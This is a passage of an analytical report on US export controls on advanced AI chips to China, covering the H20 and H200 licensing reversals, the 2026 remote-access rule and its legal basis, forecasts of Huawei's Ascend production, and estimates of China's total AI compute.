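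BIS controls any HBM stack with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimeter of area. All the HBM in production when it set this limit exceeded it. The control covers memory sold separately. Once a manufacturer has mounted the memory beside a processor, BIS judges the finished chip by the processor's TPP and density, so every H20 lawfully exported to China included 96 gigabytes of HBM.

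Foundry customers can also hide whom they are designing for. TSMC made processors in 2024 that turned up in Huawei's AI chips. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and packaging companies to presume that a processor from a 16-nanometer or newer process is a controlled AI chip, unless BIS trusts the designer or a reliable packager confirms that the finished product has too few transistors to be one. This puts the burden of proof on the companies, which have the designs.

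### The H20 and H200 in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement covered chips that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth, so officials had by then accepted that limiting total processing performance (TPP) alone was not enough. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July the government reversed course and promised licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

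Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. They summoned Nvidia to answer questions about the chip's supposed security weaknesses and urged companies to buy Chinese chips. Few H20s were sold in the following months.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, with faster memory, and 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. A BIS rule of January 2026 put this into practice by moving such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including the H200 but not Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which has a TPP of 36,000. For each product, an exporter may send China no more than half as much computing power as it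 has sold to US customers. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collected its 25% share as a tariff on the chips when they entered the US from Taiwan for testing on their way to China.

More than ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, received approval to buy H200s, according to The Indian Express. But Chinese regulators held back large-scale imports, and the newspaper, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong. That would be more computing power than all the AI chips Huawei produced in 2025, about 530,000 H100 equivalents. The 600,000 figure needs some caution. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 were $2.4 billion, which would be only $4,000 per chip if they covered all 600,000. That is far below any plausible price, so if the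 figure is right, Nvidia must have sold most of the chips in other quarters or not yet counted them as sales.

Beijing has in effect accepted a chip shortage to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. Estimates of how much large H200 imports would help Chinese AI differ, but a US licence alone is clearly not enough to get the chips to Chinese buyers.

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and that its forecasts included none. She did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jensen Huang, the leading advocate of selling to China, had left as chief executive the week before, and members of Congress from both parties were pressing the company over its Chinese business. No new ban on the H200 accompanied the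 announcement, so the halt looks like Nvidia's own decision, and a new chief executive could reverse it.

### The remote-access rule

US rules did not generally prohibit Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy, as the law firm Freshfields explained before the rules changed. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, and capacity rented abroad makes up a large part of China's supply.

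BIS filed a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone sending advanced AI chips to a foreign data center needs a licence if they know that it gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China or the other D:5 countries access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of more than 12 million, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. For the H100,

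12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

so a data center may provide 757 H100s to such companies, and the 758th brings in the licence requirement. With newer chips the number is much smaller: 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

A cluster of 757 H100s is far smaller than a frontier training cluster, which already had about 100,000 chips two years earlier, but it could still complete a training run like the final one for DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for that run, which would take roughly two months on the 2,048 H800s it used. The same run would take about 3,700 hours, or five months, on 757 H100s working as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s. The threshold limits the speed of the rented chips, not the total amount of computing, so a tenant can do a good deal of computing below it by renting for longer.

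An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips among several of its sites. BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", facilities whose networks let them work as one, even if the links are only digital. The wording seems to allow a Chinese company to rent several hundred H100s from each of many unconnected operators. That would suit inference, because separate users' requests don't need to share a machine, but it would be little use for one large training run.

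The rule also covers indirect customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a data center whose tenant is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company. The seller of the chips must obtain the data center's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data center refuses or cannot provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use. Without this presumption, a licence requirement that depends on knowledge would reward sellers for not asking.

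The rule also covers chips installed before it came out. Data centers that were already above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban, and its effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

Some uses and locations fall outside the US rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts chips that only run commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and posts, if the supplier reports the arrangement and the system does not generate new content. Compliance may be hard to check, since a customer can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model by changing the software. According to National Law Review, the rules also do not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips there have not been exported.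 A Chinese company could apparently still rent chips in one, although other laws might prevent this.

A separate part of the rule aims at smuggling. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports giving the product, its TPP, the quantity and the parties involved. The exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones, but the 12 million limit still applies to them. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Foundries have fewer ways to show that a chip is harmless if its designer, or the designer's parent company, is in one of the five countries or a country already under the controls.

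In the same document, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025 and which BIS had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The rule would have divided the world into tiers, limited how many AI chips most countries could import, and controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it would have let companies export more than twice the new threshold without a licence, up to a TPP of 26.9 million per customer each year, or about 1,700 H100s. The comparison is loose, since that allowance applied to exports to customers in most of the world, while the new threshold applies to what a data center provides to companies from embargoed countries. Still, the administration that rejected the Diffusion Rule as too strict now has a stricter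 limit on renting to Chinese companies.

### Whether BIS may regulate a rented chip

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power over the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing time moves none of these to the customer. BIS advisory opinions since 2009 treated cloud services as outside its authority, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank. WilmerHale adds that BIS itself argued for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the law to remote access. That support makes it awkward for BIS to claim it already has this power. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it has not become law.

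BIS can reasonably argue that its rule covers remote use of newly shipped chips. The rule requires a licence to send a chip abroad for certain uses, and BIS has restricted exports by use for decades, as with missile parts. The law need not treat a prohibited use differently because the user rents access to the chip remotely.

The argument is weaker for chips already in place. BIS relies on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's use as well as a change of owner. On this reading, a Malaysian operator transfers its chips when it starts serving a Chinese developer, even if the chips do not move. Operators that were serving such customers before the rule have not changed how their chips are used, and WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition they would break by continuing without a licence.

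A 2023 rule required licences for advanced chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. The most contentious claim BIS now makes is that the rule always covered chips for a data center in which a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power remotely. BIS advises violators to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments contestable.

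Companies now have to check both the old control and the new one, because a rental can fall under one but not the other. If a Chinese tenant rents 600 of a data center's 1,000 H100s, it uses 60% of the capacity and so falls under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, but its TPP of 9.5 million is below the new threshold of 12 million. If it rents 3,000 of 10,000, it uses well under half the capacity, but its TPP is far above the new threshold.

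Courts may not settle the dispute soon. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency's rules, and cloud companies that need future shipments of chips have good reason not to sue. Disagreement inside the government could matter more. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale takes that wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed over issuing it.

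### Beijing's response and the Shenzhen meeting

China's Commerce Ministry objected on 17 November, accusing the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". A company that wants the rule withdrawn has reason to stress the damage, but his remark also contradicts the view that Chinese developers hardly need foreign computing power.

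Trump and Xi Jinping met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Both leaders spoke warmly, and the Chinese account mentioned more cooperation on AI, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Beijing had strong means of retaliation. Its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States was due to expire at the end of the month, NDTV reported in *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought China should negotiate and hold off on new rare-earth controls, which would wreck the trade truce.

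The rule had not changed by 1 December, when Holland & Knight and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) described it as BIS had issued it. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, nine days before BIS stops taking comments on the rule.

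## How far China can make its own AI chips

Smugglers and foreign data centers can supply Chinese developers only with chips from companies outside China, which answer to governments that can tighten the rules. Chinese developers need no foreign licence to buy Chinese chips, so domestic production is China's long-run answer to the controls. The United States can only slow it by withholding tools and parts. Its value to China depends on how many chips Chinese factories can finish in a year and how fast each one is. Huawei's Ascend line accounts for most of the output.

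### From wafers to finished chips

Neither Huawei nor SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes its processors, publishes production figures, so analysts work through the factory steps instead. The foundry prints many copies of a processor on each silicon wafer and cuts them into separate pieces called dies, some of which have defects. A packaging company joins the working dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and spoils some chips along the way. Huawei's Ascend 910C needs two dies and eight stacks, which gives

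sets of dies = wafers × dies per wafer × share of dies that work ÷ 2

sets of memory = HBM stacks ÷ 8

finished chips = the smaller of the two × packaging yield

Multiplying the finished chips by the speed of each, in H100e, gives the compute.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Ascend processors would need at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month in 2026, or 240,000 over the year. A 910C die covers about 665 square millimeters, so roughly 80 fit on a standard wafer.

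The share of dies that work is the shakiest number. Defects land more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to catch one, and the share falls exponentially with area:

share that works = e^(−D × area)

Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimeter phone processors work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. At that defect density, 18% of 665-square-millimeter dies would work, or about 14 per wafer.

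Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory company, to make about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. Epoch AI uses a packaging yield of 80%.

| Step | Processors | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Supply in a year | 240,000 wafers | 2 million stacks |
| Working parts | 3.4 million dies | 2 million stacks |
| Needed for each 910C | 2 dies | 8 stacks |
| Complete sets | 1.7 million | 250,000 |
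| Finished chips if this side is the limit | 1.4 million | 200,000 |

Memory is by far the tightest limit on production. The 200,000 chips come to about 160,000 H100e, at the 0.8 H100e per 910C that Epoch AI's totals imply. Even doubling or halving SMIC's wafer output would not change that total. Patel and colleagues give a higher figure of 250,000 to 300,000 chips, apparently because they allow little for packaging losses. They estimate that Huawei would produce over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if China had enough memory for all the advanced dies it could make.

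With these inputs, memory would remain the limit until supply reached about 13.6 million stacks a year. Chinese companies had bought almost that many abroad, about 13 million, by the time the US controls on HBM took effect, and Huawei has been using them. Epoch AI starts with a stockpile of 208 million gigabytes (13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each) and assumes that 80% went to Huawei. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million of its 166 million gigabytes, including the memory lost in packaging. The remaining 45 million or so are enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, so the stockpile should run out in 2026.

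### Smaller dies and slower memory

Huawei changed its designs to suit these shortages. The Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026, has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each. At the same defect rate, a wafer yields about 50 good dies of that size, enough for 25 chips, compared with seven 910Cs. Each 950 has half the H100's arithmetic speed, but a wafer of 950s still provides more than twice the compute of a wafer of 910Cs.

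In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire took the 950's lower speed as a possible sign that Chinese factories were struggling to make good AI chips at scale. The yield calculation supports the view that they were struggling. But Huawei's choice of a slower chip looks like a sensible response to that difficulty, and if so, the speed of its best chip is a poor guide to total output.

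The more common version, the 950PR, probably uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones and laptops, instead of HBM. Its memory moves data about half as fast as the 910C's. Huawei intends the 950PR for the first stage of inference, called prefill, in which the chip reads the user's whole request at once. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip fetches. In the next stage, decode, the chip rereads the model's parameters from memory for every piece of the reply, so Huawei saves its scarce HBM for a second version, the 950DT.

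Using slower memory partly avoids the HBM limit. Patel and colleagues mentioned this option in 2025 but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. They expected fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026. Huawei now reportedly plans to make 750,000 of the Ascend 950PR alone.

### Why the forecasts differ

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026: 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the 910C using stockpiled and smuggled HBM, 240,000 of the 950DT with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 more with smuggled HBM. Together they would provide as much compute as 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei would make nearly twice as many chips as in 2025, but their total compute would rise by only about two thirds because more of them would be 950s.

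*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress, puts Chinese AI chip output at 1% to 2% of US production in 2026. *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's 2026 testimony to a US Senate committee, gives the numbers behind this estimate. Huawei's output is equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and US output to 6.89 million. A B300 is about 3.4 times as fast as an H100, so these figures can be converted to H100 equivalents.

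| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei chips | Compute, H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million | 880,000 | just under 4% of Nvidia |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | about 120,000 | about 0.5% of Nvidia |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | about 1.3 million | 4% of Nvidia |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | about 650,000 | under 3% of Nvidia |
| Institute for Progress | not given | 210,000 to 550,000 | 1% to 2% of US production |
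| Patel and colleagues, no smuggling | 250,000 to 300,000 | 200,000 to 240,000 | not given |

The forecasts all put Huawei's output of compute at a few percent of Nvidia's at most, but they differ from one another by a factor of about ten. Much of the spread comes from what each one counts. Patel and colleagues leave out smuggled memory and chips without HBM, while Epoch AI's higher figure includes both. Only the row for Chinese HBM comes close to describing a self-sufficient industry. It leaves out the 950PR, whose memory may well be Chinese too, and adding that chip would raise the row to about 500,000 H100e, or a little over 2% of Nvidia's output.

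Similar percentages can also come from different forecasts of compute. McGuire's aggressive case and Epoch AI's estimate both come to about 4%, but McGuire's assumptions imply about 50% more compute from Huawei than Epoch AI expects, and around 30 million H100e from Nvidia. Epoch AI now expects about 23 million H100e from Nvidia alone, which is what the Institute for Progress expected from all American designers combined.

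McGuire's aggressive scenario is equivalent to 5% of Nvidia's compute in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He meant it as an extreme, since it assumes 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate he knew of. But Patel and colleagues had already estimated 805,000 for that year, and Epoch AI has since estimated 800,000. McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis a forecast of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, though the firm's own report gave a similar figure for 2026. The US Commerce Department had said 200,000 when 2025 was already half over. If the later estimates are right, its figure was too low by a factor of about four, which is a reason to give the high cases more weight than their forecasters did. However, many of the extra chips contained Taiwanese processors and Korean memory, so they are weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

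CXMT is increasing its HBM output so fast that forecasts also depend on whether analysts treat a capacity figure as the year's average or the December level. Epoch AI uses the December level and assumes a five-month delay between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip. Together, these choices cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters.

### Output through 2030

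Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, up from 0.5% on the same basis in 2026. Nvidia's output would grow roughly fourfold over those two years. The 4% figure for 2026 is not comparable because it also counts chips with foreign memory and chips without HBM.

In this forecast, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory rises from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia a lead in total compute of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei's memory shortage eases, but its slower processors account for more of the remaining gap.

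Memory bandwidth is a better measure than arithmetic for much of inference, and by that measure Huawei's output from Chinese HBM is 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. A Chinese company might therefore pay little extra to run models on 950DTs if it could get enough of them, but that is difficult.

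Foreign memory would help Huawei make more AI chips, but not enough to catch up with Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. That much memory would be worth over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

Epoch AI offers a rougher scenario for 2030. If Chinese factories started 2 million memory wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, and used 30% of them for HBM, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100e that year. That is 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but about as much as the whole world had installed in January 2026. This scenario should worry anyone who thinks a fixed amount of compute is enough for a dangerous military or cyber capability, though it may reassure those who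 care only about the American lead.

### A Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia

Production forecasts are hard to check, but large data centers can be seen in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a site near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, that runs on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Epoch's analysts judged from the images when each building was finished, looking for completed cooling towers, moving fans, water vapor and parked cars. They estimated power use from the cooling equipment and combined it with company statements and the chips' efficiency.

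The site's first building opened in June 2025 with 19,000 H100 equivalents. By August 2026 three buildings were operating, with about 81,000 H100 equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment, at a cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The Horinger site is weak evidence about how many chips China can make. It holds the equivalent of about 15% of Huawei's 2025 output, and the location of the rest is unknown. Many of its chips probably contain foreign parts too. A teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK hynix. The site does show that Huawei can run tens of thousands of its own chips in one place.

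The next stages are slow by American standards. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to bring the site to 104,000 H100e at the end of 2026 and a fifth to bring it to 141,000 in early 2028. The fifth would use the newer 950DT chip and, on Epoch AI's figures, add about 37,000 H100e for 135 megawatts and $5.1 billion. That is less compute per megawatt and per dollar than in the three buildings already running, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to the 950DT because H100e doesn't account for its faster memory.

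### SMIC, CXMT and lithography

SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 950 on a process called N+3, which fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its finest layers with older deep ultraviolet light, exposing each layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. Epoch AI expects this method to take SMIC no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process before the end of the decade. TSMC plans to be two generations beyond 2 nanometers by then.

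Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ. Patel and colleagues put its production at 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes a plan to increase production at 7 and 5 nanometers fivefold in two years, from an implied 20,000 wafers a month to 100,000, and to reach 500,000 by 2030. The newsletter AI Central reports that SMIC is already running trial production at 5 nanometers. Huawei is also building its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer that year.

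SMIC could expand this far partly because of a gap in the equipment controls. ASML's NXT:1980 machines can make 7-nanometer chips, and in 2025 ASML could still sell them to China, even to some SMIC factories.

As long as memory limits China's AI chip production, CXMT matters more than SMIC. Patel and colleagues credit its progress in ordinary memory to strong engineers, some hired from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, and to foreign toolmakers that taught it parts of the process. They expected it to have just under 15% of world DRAM production in 2026. Little of that is HBM so far. The analysts Epoch AI relies on expect CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best.

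CXMT can still buy machines from Japanese suppliers to make the vertical connections in an HBM stack, and it can use older bonding machines at lower speed. If CXMT keeps to its schedule, the case for calling HBM a chokepoint will be much weaker by the end of the decade, at least for chips of moderate speed.

A Chinese EUV machine would remove the limit on SMIC's processes, but Epoch AI thinks one is unlikely to be ready before 2030. ASML's history supports that judgement, since it took 13 years to get from its first prototypes to mass production. China should need less time because it knows which approach works, but a prototype that prints a pattern in a laboratory is still far from a machine that prints thousands of wafers a week.

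Huawei plans to get around the limits of SMIC's existing technology by stacking two layers of processor circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. It hopes to use that technology to reach the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031. Huawei used the method in a phone processor this year and reports 54% higher density. Large AI chips are much harder to stack because both layers have to work and larger dies are more likely to have defects. At Epoch AI's figure of 70% yield for phone dies, about half of stacked pairs would work, but only about 1% of pairs of 800-square-millimeter dies would. Huawei's first Ascend AI chip with stacked circuits is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack circuits made on a far better process.

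Until then, Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascends on one fast network, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and a new system is meant to join 8,192. In a network that large, data between distant chips has to pass through shared links, which can slow the whole system. Such systems also use so many chips that, even on his aggressive forecast, McGuire calculates Huawei could build only about 600 of the largest by 2027.

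### Whether denial speeds up substitution

The usual objection to chip controls is that they create the industry they are meant to prevent. In 2015 the United States refused Intel a licence to sell processors for an upgrade to China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, citing the machine's use in nuclear weapons research. In June 2016 China's Sunway TaihuLight, whose 40,960 processors were all Chinese designs, became the world's fastest at nearly three times Tianhe-2's speed.

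Sunway is weaker evidence than the order of events suggests. The refusal can't have started the project, because Chinese engineers had been developing the processors for about a decade and had used an earlier generation in a supercomputer in 2011. The accelerator they later built to replace Intel's in Tianhe-2 is a better example of substitution caused by denial. Sunway was also weak in memory, much like Huawei's chips today, and the older Tianhe-2 still beat it on a benchmark that depends more on memory than on arithmetic. A state can pay for 41,000 processors for one prestigious machine whatever they cost, but an AI industry needs millions every year.

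Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) argues that the controls have now pushed China to its own chips for good. Chinese officials concluded from Washington's reversals over the H20 that American supply was unreliable. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200, finds the same worry that imports would tie Chinese AI to a foreign supplier which Washington could cut off at will. Brookings compares Beijing's refusal of the H200 to its long exclusion of Visa and Mastercard, which gave the Chinese network UnionPay time to match them but left Chinese merchants with worse service in the meantime.

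The comparison captures Beijing's reasoning, but a payment network can grow about as fast as it can sign up customers. Huawei can't sell chips it has no memory for, so keeping the H200 out of China doesn't give the company more to sell this year.

The Institute for Progress uses this point to argue that American chip sales would add to China's supply without doing much to slow its own production. Feith goes further and says that sales would subsidise Chinese self-reliance. He points out that China came to lead in solar panels, batteries, electric cars and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance began long before the chip rules. Those examples are good evidence that Beijing doesn't need a ban to pursue an industry, but they don't settle whether a ban makes it pursue one faster.

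The economic studies mostly measure effort. Clayton and colleagues found that Chinese companies increased their research and development after the controls, but this extra spending may or may not produce better chips. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked at software and publications instead. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers copied open-source language model projects to work on them far more than before. The weekly rate per project rose by 0.143, against 0.012 for American developers. After 2022, Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save computing power. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues present these as associations, and the period also includes the release of ChatGPT and China's own support for open-source AI. Their patent data count mentions of language models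 in American filings, which has no bearing on Chinese chipmaking.

Separating the controls on chips from the controls on tools and memory resolves much of the disagreement. Refusing to sell chips raises demand for Huawei's products and encourages investment in Chinese suppliers, but refusing to sell tools and memory limits how much those suppliers can make. So far the limits on supply have had the larger effect. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia's best chips are about seven times as fast as Huawei's, and the ratio should reach 17.5 next year. McGuire's forecast from the companies' published plans is nearly the same.

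Export controls have most clearly helped Huawei in software. Its programming tools, CANN, are much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. But DeepSeek has since adapted its V4 model to run on Ascends, according to Brookings. Each such project exposes faults that Huawei can fix. Chinese developers would have had little reason to do this work if they could choose their chips freely. Unlike chip production, improving the software doesn't require imported machines.

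### What lost sales cost American suppliers

Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. In the quarter to July 2025, it recorded no H20 sales there, and its worldwide H20 revenue fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. Its data-center computing revenue fell 1% from the previous quarter but was 50% higher than a year earlier.

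Huawei has taken part of China's AI chip market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Nvidia earned about $12 billion from the H20 in 2024.

So far, Nvidia's accounts give little support to American chip designers' argument that they need Chinese revenue to pay for research. The company's research and development spending rose from $7.3 billion in its 2023 financial year, which ended a few months after the first controls, to $12.9 billion two years later. It might have spent even more if it had kept its lost sales to China. But while chips are scarce, Nvidia can usually sell elsewhere what it can't ship to China. The loss would be much more serious if demand elsewhere weakened, because Nvidia would by then have lost its Chinese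 customers to Huawei, and possibly some customers in other countries too.

The toolmakers are more exposed. Patel and colleagues found that several of the main Japanese suppliers have earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. Whenever the United States imposes controls before its allies do, these companies take the American firms' orders at good prices. The American firms lose revenue that would have paid for their next generation of machines, and the Chinese factories still get their tools.

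## Counting the compute available to Chinese developers

Chinese developers use chips accumulated over several years, some of them in other countries, so a year of factory output is only part of the compute available to them. Nobody publishes a reliable total, so analysts estimate it from company accounts, court cases, customs records and rough guesses about foreign data centers.

### Adding up four sources

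The fullest public estimate is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article by Aqib Zakaria in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Zakaria added up the chips Chinese customers bought legally from foreign companies, smuggled chips, chips designed by Chinese companies, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The total is about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

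| Source of compute | Median estimate, H100e | 90% range, H100e | Share of total | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% | Sellers' accounts |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 16% | Simulation based on reported cases |
| Designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% | Reported shipments and chip specifications |
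| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% | Simulation based on known data centers |

Legal purchases are the most certain part of the count, because the sellers are public companies that report their Chinese revenue. Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s before the October 2022 controls, equal to 62,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia then sold them 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, versions with slower links between chips, which add another 155,000 H100e. After October 2023 they bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. AMD's chips add about 22,000 H100e. The AMD figure looks too high, because the MI308X, the chip AMD adapted for China, is counted as two thirds of an H100, and a chip that fast would have needed a licence. Correcting it would lower the legal total by less than 5%.

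ChinaTalk left out orders for Nvidia's H200 because Beijing and Washington had not settled whether the chips could be delivered. If the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong reached mainland buyers, they would more than double the legal total.

Huawei accounts for 78% of the compute from Chinese designers, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but each has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so together they come to 70,500 H100e. Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon, Hygon and five smaller companies supply the rest. Many of the Huawei chips contain Taiwanese processors and Korean memory, so Chinese factories could not have produced the total of 904,000 H100e by themselves.

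Zakaria's range for the total, 1.8 million to 4.8 million, is wider than it needs to be. It adds the four low ends and the four high ends, but the four estimates are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low. If their errors were unrelated, the usual way of combining them would give a range of roughly 2.2 million to 4 million. Some of the errors might even offset one another. For example, a chip missing from a Malaysian data center belongs in the smuggled total if it went to China, but may belong in the rented total if it stayed in Malaysia.

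ChinaTalk also published an estimate by Nick Corvino of how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve the models they are known to run. His answer was also roughly 2.8 million H100e, and the two analysts compared notes only after they had finished. Their agreement is some evidence that neither estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, which is about as much accuracy as ChinaTalk claims. It is weak evidence for 2.8 million rather than 2 million or 4 million, since two wide ranges can easily share a midpoint by chance. The methods also measure slightly different things, because Zakaria's count includes idle and burned-out chips, which an estimate based on need should leave out.

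An official Chinese figure provides a rough check on the number of chips inside the country. According to a reader's comment under Zakaria's article, a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second, about what an H100 performs in 16-bit arithmetic. The figure therefore equals about 1.6 million H100s if it counts 16-bit operations, or half that if it counts 8-bit ones. The 16-bit reading is close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million without the rented chips, but the comment does not include the precision, and officials may not know about every smuggled server.

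### Smuggled chips

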